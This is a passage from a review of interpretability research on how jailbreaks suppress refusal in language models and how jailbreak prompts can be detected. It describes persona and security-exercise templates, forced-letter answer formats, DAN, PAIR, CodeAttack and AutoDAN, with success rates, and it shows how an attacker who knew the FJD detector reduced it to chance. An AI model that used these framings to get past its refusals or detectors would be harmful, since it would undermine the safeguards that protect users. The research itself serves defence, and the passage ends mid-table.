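The score is a poor test for any single request because it is an average over a group, and the models could still refuse when less than a third of the original difference remained. The name "refusal transfer" is also too strong, since the formula compares harmful with harmless requests and doesn't measure refusal directly.

The pattern also appears in a larger model and in one that reasons. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 34.2% of AdvBench requests in the security-exercise template, compared with 2.5% of plain requests. The 8B version gave harmful answers to 82.2% with the same template, in a separate run on about half as many requests. Refusal transfer on the 70B model was 0.067 when the template led to a harmful answer and 0.174 when the model still refused. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-14B reduced harmful answers only from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench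 and left them at about 88% on HarmBench.

### Repairing the states before the reply

A weaker signal just before the reply might accompany compliance without causing it. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and added the missing difference, r − d, to the hidden states at the post-instruction tokens. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request that the templates had stopped it from refusing. Removing or reversing the difference in plain requests led to non-refusals in up to 96.8% of cases.

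These are best-case figures, because the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to calculate them and then picked the strongest result. The repair's effect also depended on the template. On Qwen3-14B, it raised refusals by 99.2 points with the security-exercise template but by only 0.2 points with the military one.

A second set of edits targeted individual parts of the template. For each part, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state with it from the average without it, then added the difference to the hidden states of prompts that contained the part. This moves the hidden states towards what they would have been without those words. The researchers tested the edits on 258 AdvBench requests that they hadn't used in the calculation. The table gives the change in harmful answers, in percentage points, averaged over two templates and two layers.

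| Part whose effect the edit reverses | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, no persona | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions, no persona | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario, persona present | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Closing instructions, persona present | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona, other parts present | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

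Every edit reduced harmful answers when the template lacked the persona, but most edits had much less effect when the template included it. A correction designed for one combination of parts may therefore fail when an attacker adds another part.

The edits are also unsuitable as a defence in this form. Reversing the scenario's effect without the persona raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and by 87.4 points on Gemma. On Gemma, the edit seems to have increased refusal almost regardless of whether the request was harmful.

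A persona may still be able to control refusal, despite the small numbers for the persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering a Llama model towards a compliant persona cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% on a 313-prompt benchmark. Removing the persona direction at a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Since such a late change restores refusals, the model has presumably computed the refusal signal by then, and the persona stops that signal from affecting the reply. However, steering may be much stronger than a written persona, and it also produced more degenerate output.

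### The components involved in Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers then used the security-exercise template, without its persona, to look for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce these effects. They applied activation patching to the outputs of individual components at the post-instruction tokens. For example, in a run with the scenario, they replaced a component's output with its output for the same request without the scenario.

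Replacing three attention heads in layer 15 together reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points on the 258 requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). For the closing instructions, replacing a multilayer perceptron (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 10 had the largest effect, reducing harmful answers by 33.3 points. Replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced them by 29.5 points. The researchers had chosen these components in advance, but at least 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses of the same model, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

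Random groups of three heads served as controls in layer 15. Of the two groups that contained none of the selected heads, one had almost no effect and the other raised harmful answers by 16.3 points. Replacing heads outside the selected set can therefore change how often the model gives harmful answers, but here it didn't reproduce the reduction seen with the selected heads. A third group reduced harmful answers by 37.2 points, but it included one of the selected heads.

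These replacements were more selective than the earlier edits, changing refusals of harmless requests by less than one point. But even before any replacement, only 14.3% of the replies to those requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off-topic. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether the replacements would preserve good answers.

The reverse replacement worked less well. Inserting the layer-15 outputs from a run with the scenario into a run without it raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, and doing the same with the layer-12 heads raised them by only 1.2 points. These heads help maintain the effect when the rest of the template is present, but their outputs are not enough to reproduce it.

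Two further tests did not establish what the components do. The researchers suspected that the layer-15 heads distinguish requests to carry out an activity from requests to analyse it. When they moved the heads' outputs from prompts of the first kind into prompts of the second, the rate of harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But moving the outputs between two analysis prompts with different wording also lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25.0 in another. The heads therefore respond to wording as well, and perhaps not to the proposed distinction at all.

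The other test concerned the closing instructions. On 32 requests, replacing the output of the layer-10 perceptron reduced harmful answers by 40.6 percentage points, replacing the outputs of the layer-12 heads reduced them by 34.4, and replacing both reduced them by 53.1. If the perceptron worked through those heads, restoring the heads' original outputs should have cancelled some of the perceptron's effect, but harmful answers still fell by 40.6 points. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim that these components influence refusal, but they don't claim to have found the circuit that connects them.

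### When an answer format is enough

Ordinary formatting can suppress refusal without any persona or story. Epifantsev and colleagues showed this with the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP. They made an open-ended version by removing the answer options and rewording 830 questions so that they still made sense. They ran this version ten times on Llama-3.1-8B and eight times on Qwen3-8B.

When the models had to answer with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused. It could evidently answer the refused questions too, and the format determined whether it did.

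To find where the two formats diverge, the researchers used the tuned lens, a method that estimates a next-token distribution at every layer. Normally the model turns only its final hidden state into logits. The tuned lens first applies a trained linear map that converts an intermediate hidden state into an estimate of the final one:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, A_ℓ and b_ℓ define the trained map for that layer, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W converts the result to logits. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between this estimate and the model's actual output.

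For open-ended questions on Llama, the probability of the refusal token "I" rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further for questions the model usually refused. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and "I" stayed near zero at every layer. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast, with the correct letter's probability jumping between layers 22 and 25.

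The method may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers trained a separate lens for each format, and the model almost always answers multiple-choice prompts with a letter. A lens trained only on those prompts could learn to favour letters and miss a weak refusal signal in the middle layers.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states and a refusal direction, computed as a difference in means from a separate set of prompts. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.036 in multiple-choice form. A reference set of harmful prompts scored about 0.34 and harmless prompts about 0.03, so by this measure a hazardous question with answer options looks almost harmless. The researchers didn't measure a separate harmfulness direction, so the result doesn't show whether the format keeps the model from detecting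 the harm or only stops it from refusing.

The researchers tested causation by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the logits of the four answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect.

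Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as refusal re-emerging once the competing process is weaker. A simpler possible explanation is that disabling the heads, which were chosen for raising the letters' logits, lowered the correct letter's logit without changing the computation behind refusal. A fall of about two points would be enough to produce the roughly sevenfold rise in the odds of "I" against the correct letter. The correct letter also remained about 13 times as likely as "I", so the model would still normally have answered.

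The test of the prompt's parts is more convincing. The instruction to reply with a single letter caused the large difference in refusal described earlier, while a sentence introducing the item as multiple choice did not. The instruction had the same effect in the system message and the user's message, and in all three wordings tested. But it always appeared with the introductory sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well alone.

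The instruction also had this effect on Qwen3-8B, but the internal evidence for that model is much weaker. Similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats, with only 67 refused questions to compare. Disabling heads did not restore refusal.

A forced choice can draw out full answers as well as single letters, which reveal little harmful detail. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions whose four options were all harmful and tested them on 14 models. They counted a reply as a severe failure only if it contained concrete steps or other information that would make the harm substantially easier to carry out. On the Chinese version, the average rate of severe failures across all model configurations rose from 4.7% for open-ended questions to 53.4% when the prompt asked the model to choose an option and explain why. The English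 results were similar.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful options in these multiple-choice questions with harmless ones, keeping the question and format the same, the rate of severe failures on four models fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%. The multiple-choice layout alone was therefore not enough to produce detailed harmful answers.

Adding a fifth option that let the model refuse cut the attack success rate on the English questions from 34.3% to 1.3% on GPT-4o, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o seems to have failed largely because it had no permitted way to refuse. Llama chose the refusal option in only 2% of cases.

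## Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

A role-play template and an instruction to answer with a single letter can both stop a model from refusing. If they do this through the same internal change, a developer who prevents that change also gains some protection against new types of jailbreak. If each type works differently, the developer needs a separate fix for each, and new types will often succeed.

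### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in a model's hidden states when a request is placed inside the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran also made other types less successful, including ones with quite different wording. The researchers used random vectors as a control.

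A vector that captured only the style of its own jailbreak shouldn't transfer to others like this. But the transfer doesn't require the jailbreaks to share a cause. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so adding this direction can cause refusal whatever the prompt's wording. If each jailbreak vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting any of them will push the model towards refusal. The jailbreaks would then all reduce refusal, but could do so in different ways.

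Ball and colleagues examined one possible shared mechanism, that jailbreaks suppress the model's harmfulness feature. Effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced this feature in most of the models. The reduction was weakest in MPT-7B. If suppression were the whole explanation, jailbreak types that reduced the feature more would succeed more often, but the size of the reduction did not track the success rate. The evidence is also correlational. In the version published in 2026, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery claim only that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

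*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the same work for a different point, that jailbreak strategies alter the representation of harmfulness in distinct ways. Both readings could be right if many jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study by Zou and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with jailbreaks suppressing that signal, because the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

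### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that different attacks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which makes 10,500 combinations. They report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 requests without an attack. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

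When the test set contained the same attack methods as the training set, the probes were more than 80% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. The probes transferred consistently better only on Ministral-8B, which the paper describes as not safety-tuned.

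This is evidence against a single feature that predicts success for every attack, but the probes may also have transferred poorly because they learned to recognise the attack method rather than what makes an individual attempt work. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On Ministral-8B, for example, the median was 26% and the best method exceeded 90%. If one method succeeded 90% of the time and another 10%, with equal numbers of attempts, a probe that recognised only the method could predict success on these two with 90% accuracy, but it would be useless on a third.

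The same paper contains some evidence that different jailbreaks share a common component. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to guide changes to the model's hidden states while it responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Changes in one direction nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, while changes in the other reduced it about as much as supervised safety fine-tuning did. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. Since the test requests contained no jailbreak, the probes must have picked up something that affects compliance outside the attacks they were trained on.

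The experiments by Ball and Kirch also measure different things. Ball's jailbreak vectors measure the average effect of a jailbreak compared with no jailbreak, while Kirch's success probes have to distinguish attempts that work from attempts that fail. Two attacks could move hidden states in much the same direction on average, yet succeed or fail for different reasons.

### Harmfulness and refusal under three attacks

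In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used separate harmfulness and refusal directions to compare attacks, measuring them at the same token positions as in Zhao and colleagues' study. They tested a persona template (DAN), a method in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request (PAIR), and a method that presents the request as code to complete (CodeAttack). The table describes the successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, measured at layer 27.

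| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Below zero | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The researchers report similar patterns on Qwen2.5-7B. The persona leaves the harm detectable but prevents refusal, while code framing makes the prompt look almost harmless on both measures. These different failures fit the earlier finding that templates can disable detection, refusal or both.

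PAIR is the exception because the refusal signal is present and the model answers anyway. This contradicts the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply, but it agrees with a result from *JailbreakLens*, in which PAIR left the refusal head of Llama-2-7B at full strength. Either something outweighs the refusal signal, or the direction measures something other than an imminent refusal in these prompts.

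The comparison also depends on which layer is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. At layer 12, a jailbreak that lowers one will nearly always appear to lower the other, so an experimenter who looked only there could conclude that all three attacks work the same way.

The signals during the reply call for more caution. Because the peaks came at different positions, Chua and colleagues read each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a brief rise could look like a strong signal throughout the reply. They interpret the return of both signals as recognition that comes too late to change the reply. They tested only one attack of each broad type, so it is unclear whether another persona or code format would give the same pattern.

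### One refusal direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many directions can control refusal. They counted a direction only if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without disturbing replies to harmless ones. The original result of Arditi and colleagues had suggested that a single direction controls refusal, in which case different jailbreaks would probably all act on that direction.

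These directions form a cone. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions, the cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i at least 0 and not all of them 0

A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

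A cone alone doesn't prove that there are several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction t, halfway between two perpendicular directions. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with t, so adding either one strengthens refusal. For a hidden state that lies along t, removing either one halves the signal, which might be enough to stop a refusal. With five perpendicular directions equally close to t, removing one would cut the signal by only a fifth, so the single-direction explanation is less convincing for cones with more dimensions.

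Perpendicular directions can also interact. Removing b₁ at one layer leaves the projection onto b₂ unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new states from the altered one. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

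They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have a smaller effect. On Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together steadily increased the effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers gave no such gain.

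This is better evidence that refusal has several components. But the components could still be separate inputs to one later decision, and removing more of them would then also have a larger effect. The researchers also optimised all the directions for the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. Text in the prompt can weaken at least one of the directions, and suffixes optimised to do this produced jailbreaks 36% of the time. Ordinary templates are not optimised for this, however, and may not use the direction at all.

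A third account separates the reason for a refusal from the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests.

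Steering with any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. At the chosen strength, Gemma-2-9B refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. The wording of its responses varied, however. A direction computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one computed from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human.

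Rates that close to 100% can hide differences between directions, and according to the paper, the non-safety directions reached saturation slightly more gradually. Removing directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
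| From a single category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From all categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a substantial common component. Some of the poor transfer from single categories may be noise, because they estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, a quarter as many as Arditi and colleagues used.

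The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the common component. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it by examining the texts on which it is active. On Gemma and Llama, a small core of features was active across refusal categories. Many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few categories. Steering with ten refusal features per category again raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, while random features had a much weaker effect.

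The researchers read these features at the token just before the reply, where they expected to find the model's commitment to a certain kind of response, so some overlap between categories is unsurprising. Earlier tokens might show more differences. The categories also describe why a model refuses, not how a jailbreak prevents it from refusing.

### Experiments that would separate these views

The three accounts of refusal lead to different predictions about jailbreaks. A researcher could test these predictions by measuring several refusal directions under many jailbreak types, then restoring one direction at a time to its level for the plain request.

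| Account | What jailbreaks should weaken | Effect of restoring one direction |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal direction | The same direction for every type | Refusal returns for every type |
| Several independent directions | Different directions for different types | Refusal returns only for some types |
| Category-specific directions with a shared core | Mainly the shared core | Refusal returns for most types, but its wording varies |

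The restored amounts would have to be small and similar in size, because a strong enough push along almost any of these directions produces refusal. The model should still answer harmless requests inside the same templates. It would also help to choose the directions using some jailbreak types and test them on others, as Kirch and colleagues did with their probes. A result like PAIR's, where the refusal signal never fell, would count against all three accounts unless another direction had weakened.

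### Explaining one successful jailbreak

All of these studies average over many prompts, which can hide differences in why individual jailbreaks work. Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA (local, causal explanations), looks for a few changes that would make a single successful jailbreak fail. It compares the jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refused.

Activation patching normally requires two prompts with matching tokens, but a jailbreak may be many times longer than the plain user message. LOCA repeats or skips the plain message's hidden states to match the number in the jailbreak. For example, if the plain message has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 40, each plain token corresponds to four in the jailbreak. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

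The next step is to choose what to patch. Trying every feature at every token would take too many runs, so the method estimates how much each patch would change the KL divergence between the two first-token distributions. Let p_o be the distribution for the refused prompt and p_j the one for the jailbreak. For token i, with jailbreak state h_j and matched state h_o, and a feature with direction v,

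estimated change = [∇KL(p_o ‖ p_j) · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

The gradient ∇ is with respect to h_j. The first factor is the rate at which the KL changes as the hidden state moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move it. If the rate is 2 nats per unit and the patch would move the state by −0.5, the estimated change is −1 nat. LOCA picks the token and feature with the most negative estimate and replaces only that feature's component. When v has length 1, the new state is

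h_new = h_j − (h_j · v)v + (h_o · v)v

The model then runs again with the patch in place, and LOCA recalculates all the estimates before choosing the next patch, because one patch can change the effect of another. The search can stop once the most likely first token is the one that began the original refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated and actual changes in KL had a correlation of 0.81 over 28,000 patches, with the largest errors at layer 3.

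Kumar and Ahuja report that about six patches on average were enough to produce refusal on Llama-3.1-8B, with six to eight needed in its early layers. The other models needed more patches, about 9 for Gemma-3-27B, 10 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-2-2B, and the changes worked reliably only from later layers. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to the same task, average their estimates over tokens and choose all the patches at once. They usually failed to produce refusal even after 20 patches. On Gemma-2-2B, removing the recalculation made LOCA perform worse, as did removing both the recalculation and the token-specific estimates.

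The comparison somewhat favours LOCA because it optimises the first-token distribution and the main scores depend on the first token. The researchers also generated whole replies for 50 jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using all 20 patches. LOCA still left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other methods at every layer tested. However, the average of six patches is for changing the first token, so a complete refusal may need more.

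On Llama-3.1-8B, most patches at layer 3 fell within the user's message, on both words and punctuation. At layer 7 there was no strong preference between the message and the post-instruction tokens. By layer 15 the patches had shifted towards the post-instruction tokens, with most of the rest on punctuation in the user's message. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar shift. This agrees with earlier evidence that information about harm starts in the request and reaches the reply through the post-instruction tokens.

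It mattered surprisingly little which token of the plain harmful request LOCA copied from. Matching the tokens of the two user messages at random worked about as well as matching them in order. The researchers suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information. Patching can therefore be used to find which part of the jailbreak is sensitive, but not which word of the plain request supplied the missing information.

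In a case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined an AutoDAN jailbreak that uses a supposed developer mode to get Llama-3.1-8B to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 produced a refusal. The first, at a post-instruction token, strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests and reduced the KL divergence to 0.77 nats. The second, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature associated with harmless requests for program code and reduced the divergence to 0.04 nats. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the template both suppressed the harm-related feature and made the request resemble a coding task.

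The explanation at layer 3 is much less clear. It took five patches, the first within an instruction to make up missing information. The features involved were active on generic text, website notices and descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. The researchers think they probably misread what that feature means.

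Even the layer-11 explanation is tentative, because strengthening a harm-related feature just before the reply might restore refusal under many jailbreaks, including some that never weakened that feature much. LOCA limits this problem by moving each feature only to its level in the refused prompt, but a change that restores refusal doesn't necessarily reverse the change that removed it. Running LOCA on many jailbreaks and checking whether the same features recur within each type, or across types, would give direct evidence on whether different jailbreaks work in the same way.

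### How far the two accounts are compatible

The claims that jailbreaks share a mechanism and that each attack has its own mostly concern different stages of the model's processing. A successful jailbreak makes the model answer a request it would normally refuse, so we should expect some similarity near the reply, whatever happened earlier. Jailbreak vectors can transfer between attacks because they counteract this shared outcome. Jailbreaks differ mainly in how they produce it, since a persona can leave the harm detectable while code framing hides it. A core of shared refusal features with many specialised ones around it could explain both the similarity and the differences.

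Not all jailbreaks pass through the same final state, since PAIR can succeed with the refusal signal still present. Kirch and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly between jailbreaks at the last token of the prompt, where a common state should have been easiest to find.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore more useful for fixing models than for explaining why jailbreaks work. Pushing hidden states towards refusal can block attacks that avoid refusal in different ways. But a fix that acts only when it detects a harmfulness signal will probably miss attacks like CodeAttack, which produce little of that signal.

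## Detecting jailbreak prompts from probabilities and hidden states

A developer can block many jailbreaks by running a detector alongside the model, without fixing the model itself. The detector scores each prompt or conversation, and the system refuses or checks further when the score passes a threshold. The score can use evidence from four sources.

| Evidence | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
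|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | Text only | A second model, small or large | Fluent templates look like ordinary writing |
| First-token distribution | Token probabilities | Almost none | The signal can point the wrong way on some models |
| Hidden states | The model's internals | Very little for a simple probe | Unfamiliar attacks, and attackers who know the detector |
| The reply | Text only | Generating the reply, then a second model | Replies in code or disguised language |

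Hidden states are cheap to use because the model computes them anyway, but only whoever runs the model can get at them.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

At any threshold, a detector has a detection rate (the share of jailbreaks it flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags). Neither gives the share of alerts that are real, which also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If a fraction π of prompts are jailbreaks, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f,

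share of alerts that are real = π·d / [π·d + (1 − π)·f]

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector flags 95% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 8.7%, would be real. Catching every jailbreak would raise that share to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

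Many papers instead report the AUC (also written AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many jailbreaks at the very low false-alarm rates that a busy service needs.

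### Perplexity and other checks on the prompt

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})]

If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish has far higher perplexity than normal prose, so a perplexity filter should catch machine-optimised suffixes but few other jailbreak prompts.

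Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, ran such a filter on nine types of jailbreak written for five open models. It caught 33% to 85% of GCG prompts, depending on the model, but only 1% of jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. (The paper labels these figures accuracy. They can only be detection rates, because half the test prompts were harmless, and a filter that flagged nothing would have been right 50% of the time. Several of the filter's scores are 0%.)

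The filter also caught 95% of harmful requests translated into Zulu. But the harmless prompts were in English, so the filter would probably flag harmless questions in Zulu too.

Some attacks are even less surprising to a language model than ordinary requests. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on an attack called Cipher, which wraps the request in a fixed format with worked examples. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.007 to 0.027 against it, because the jailbreaks nearly always had lower perplexity than the harmless prompts.

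Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify harmful content, does better. It caught an average of 62% of the jailbreaks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it was weakest on translated and Base64-encoded requests, and it requires running a second language model on every prompt. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and compares the replies. In Chen and colleagues' timing test on Llama-2, SmoothLLM increased the time for a batch of prompts from 394 to 1,568 seconds.

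### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues proposed using the model's confidence in its first token, defined as the highest probability in the next-token distribution, to detect jailbreak prompts. They found that Llama-2-7B's first-token confidence was usually lower when the prompt was a jailbreak. Their explanation is that competing objectives and mismatched generalisation both leave the model with several plausible ways to start.

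Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) adds two steps to this. It first places a short, benign instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant." This tends to raise the model's confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks, perhaps because a jailbreak template draws most of the model's attention to itself. It then divides the logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax:

confidence = max_v exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

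The system flags the prompt if the confidence is below a threshold. The temperature used for detection doesn't affect how the reply is sampled.

Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a three-token vocabulary.

| Logits | Top probability, τ = 1 | Top probability, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: 10, 9, 1 | 0.731 | 0.618 |
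| Prompt B: 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

At temperature 1, the model is more confident on prompt B than on prompt A. A's second-ranked token is close behind its first, while B's second and third tokens are both further behind. Raising the temperature makes both of these B tokens more likely, but A's third token is so far behind that its probability barely rises. The researchers observed that the lower-ranked logits are more even for jailbreaks, as in B, so a temperature above 1 should lower confidence more for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

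The table gives AUCs for two attacks, AutoDAN and Cipher. The models are the chat version of Llama-2 and two sizes of Vicuna.

| Attack | Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Perplexity | 0.817 | 0.745 | 0.789 |
| AutoDAN | First-token confidence | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| AutoDAN | FJD | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.937 |
| Cipher | Perplexity | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
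| Cipher | First-token confidence | 0.964 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| Cipher | FJD | 0.990 | 0.863 | 0.888 |

On Vicuna-13B, first-token confidence alone had an AUC of 0.047 against AutoDAN, so the model was nearly always more confident about the jailbreak than about a harmless prompt. Reversing the rule would give 0.953 on that model but only 0.113 on Llama-2-7B. Confidence therefore helps separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts on both models, but in opposite directions. The Vicuna result isn't surprising, because a template that succeeds in prescribing the opening or forcing a format should make the model very confident about its first token.

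The benign instruction seems to account for the recovery to 0.937. The first-token figures in the table already include temperature scaling, since they match the paper's separate results for scaling without the instruction. On Vicuna-7B, scaling alone raised the AUC against AutoDAN from 0.162 to 0.171, while the instruction alone raised it to 0.786. All four alternative instructions tried on Llama-2-7B improved detection of AutoDAN, but three slightly worsened detection of Cipher. The researchers also trained an artificial instruction, made of vectors rather than words, on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. It raised the AUC on Vicuna-7B to 0.997 for AutoDAN and to 0.931 for Cipher, which was not in its training data.

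FJD added only two seconds to a 394-second batch. It works with any interface that returns token probabilities. On ChatGPT-3.5 it reached AUCs of 0.943 to 0.955, though only against attacks written for other models.

The six models in the main tests, from the Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco families, all date from 2023. The researchers tested the newest model in the paper, Llama-3-8B, only on transferred attacks, with AUCs of 0.877 to 0.935. They acknowledge that sensitivity to the added instruction varies between models and versions, so these figures are a weak guide to how well FJD would work on a 2026 model, especially one that reasons before it answers.

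An attacker who had the model's weights and knew about the detector reduced FJD's AUC on Vicuna-7B to 0.476, which is no better than guessing. Attacks prepared the same way on Llama-2 or Guanaco and then used on Vicuna-7B were much easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.9. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, but this helps little once the method leaks or an attacker guesses it.

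### Entropy across intermediate layers

First-token confidence uses one distribution, from the last layer at the last position. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, instead followed the model's uncertainty through the whole prompt, at eight layers. They used the logit lens, which works like the tuned lens but without the trained correction. At each prompt token t and layer ℓ, this gives a next-token distribution p, whose entropy is

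H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely.

The researchers compared the average level of entropy with its trend along the prompt. One trend measure, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Another measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions and is the share of pairs where entropy rises minus the share where it falls. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Entropy rises in one of the six pairs and falls in five, so Kendall's τ is −0.67.

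The table gives AUCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model, averaged over six pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
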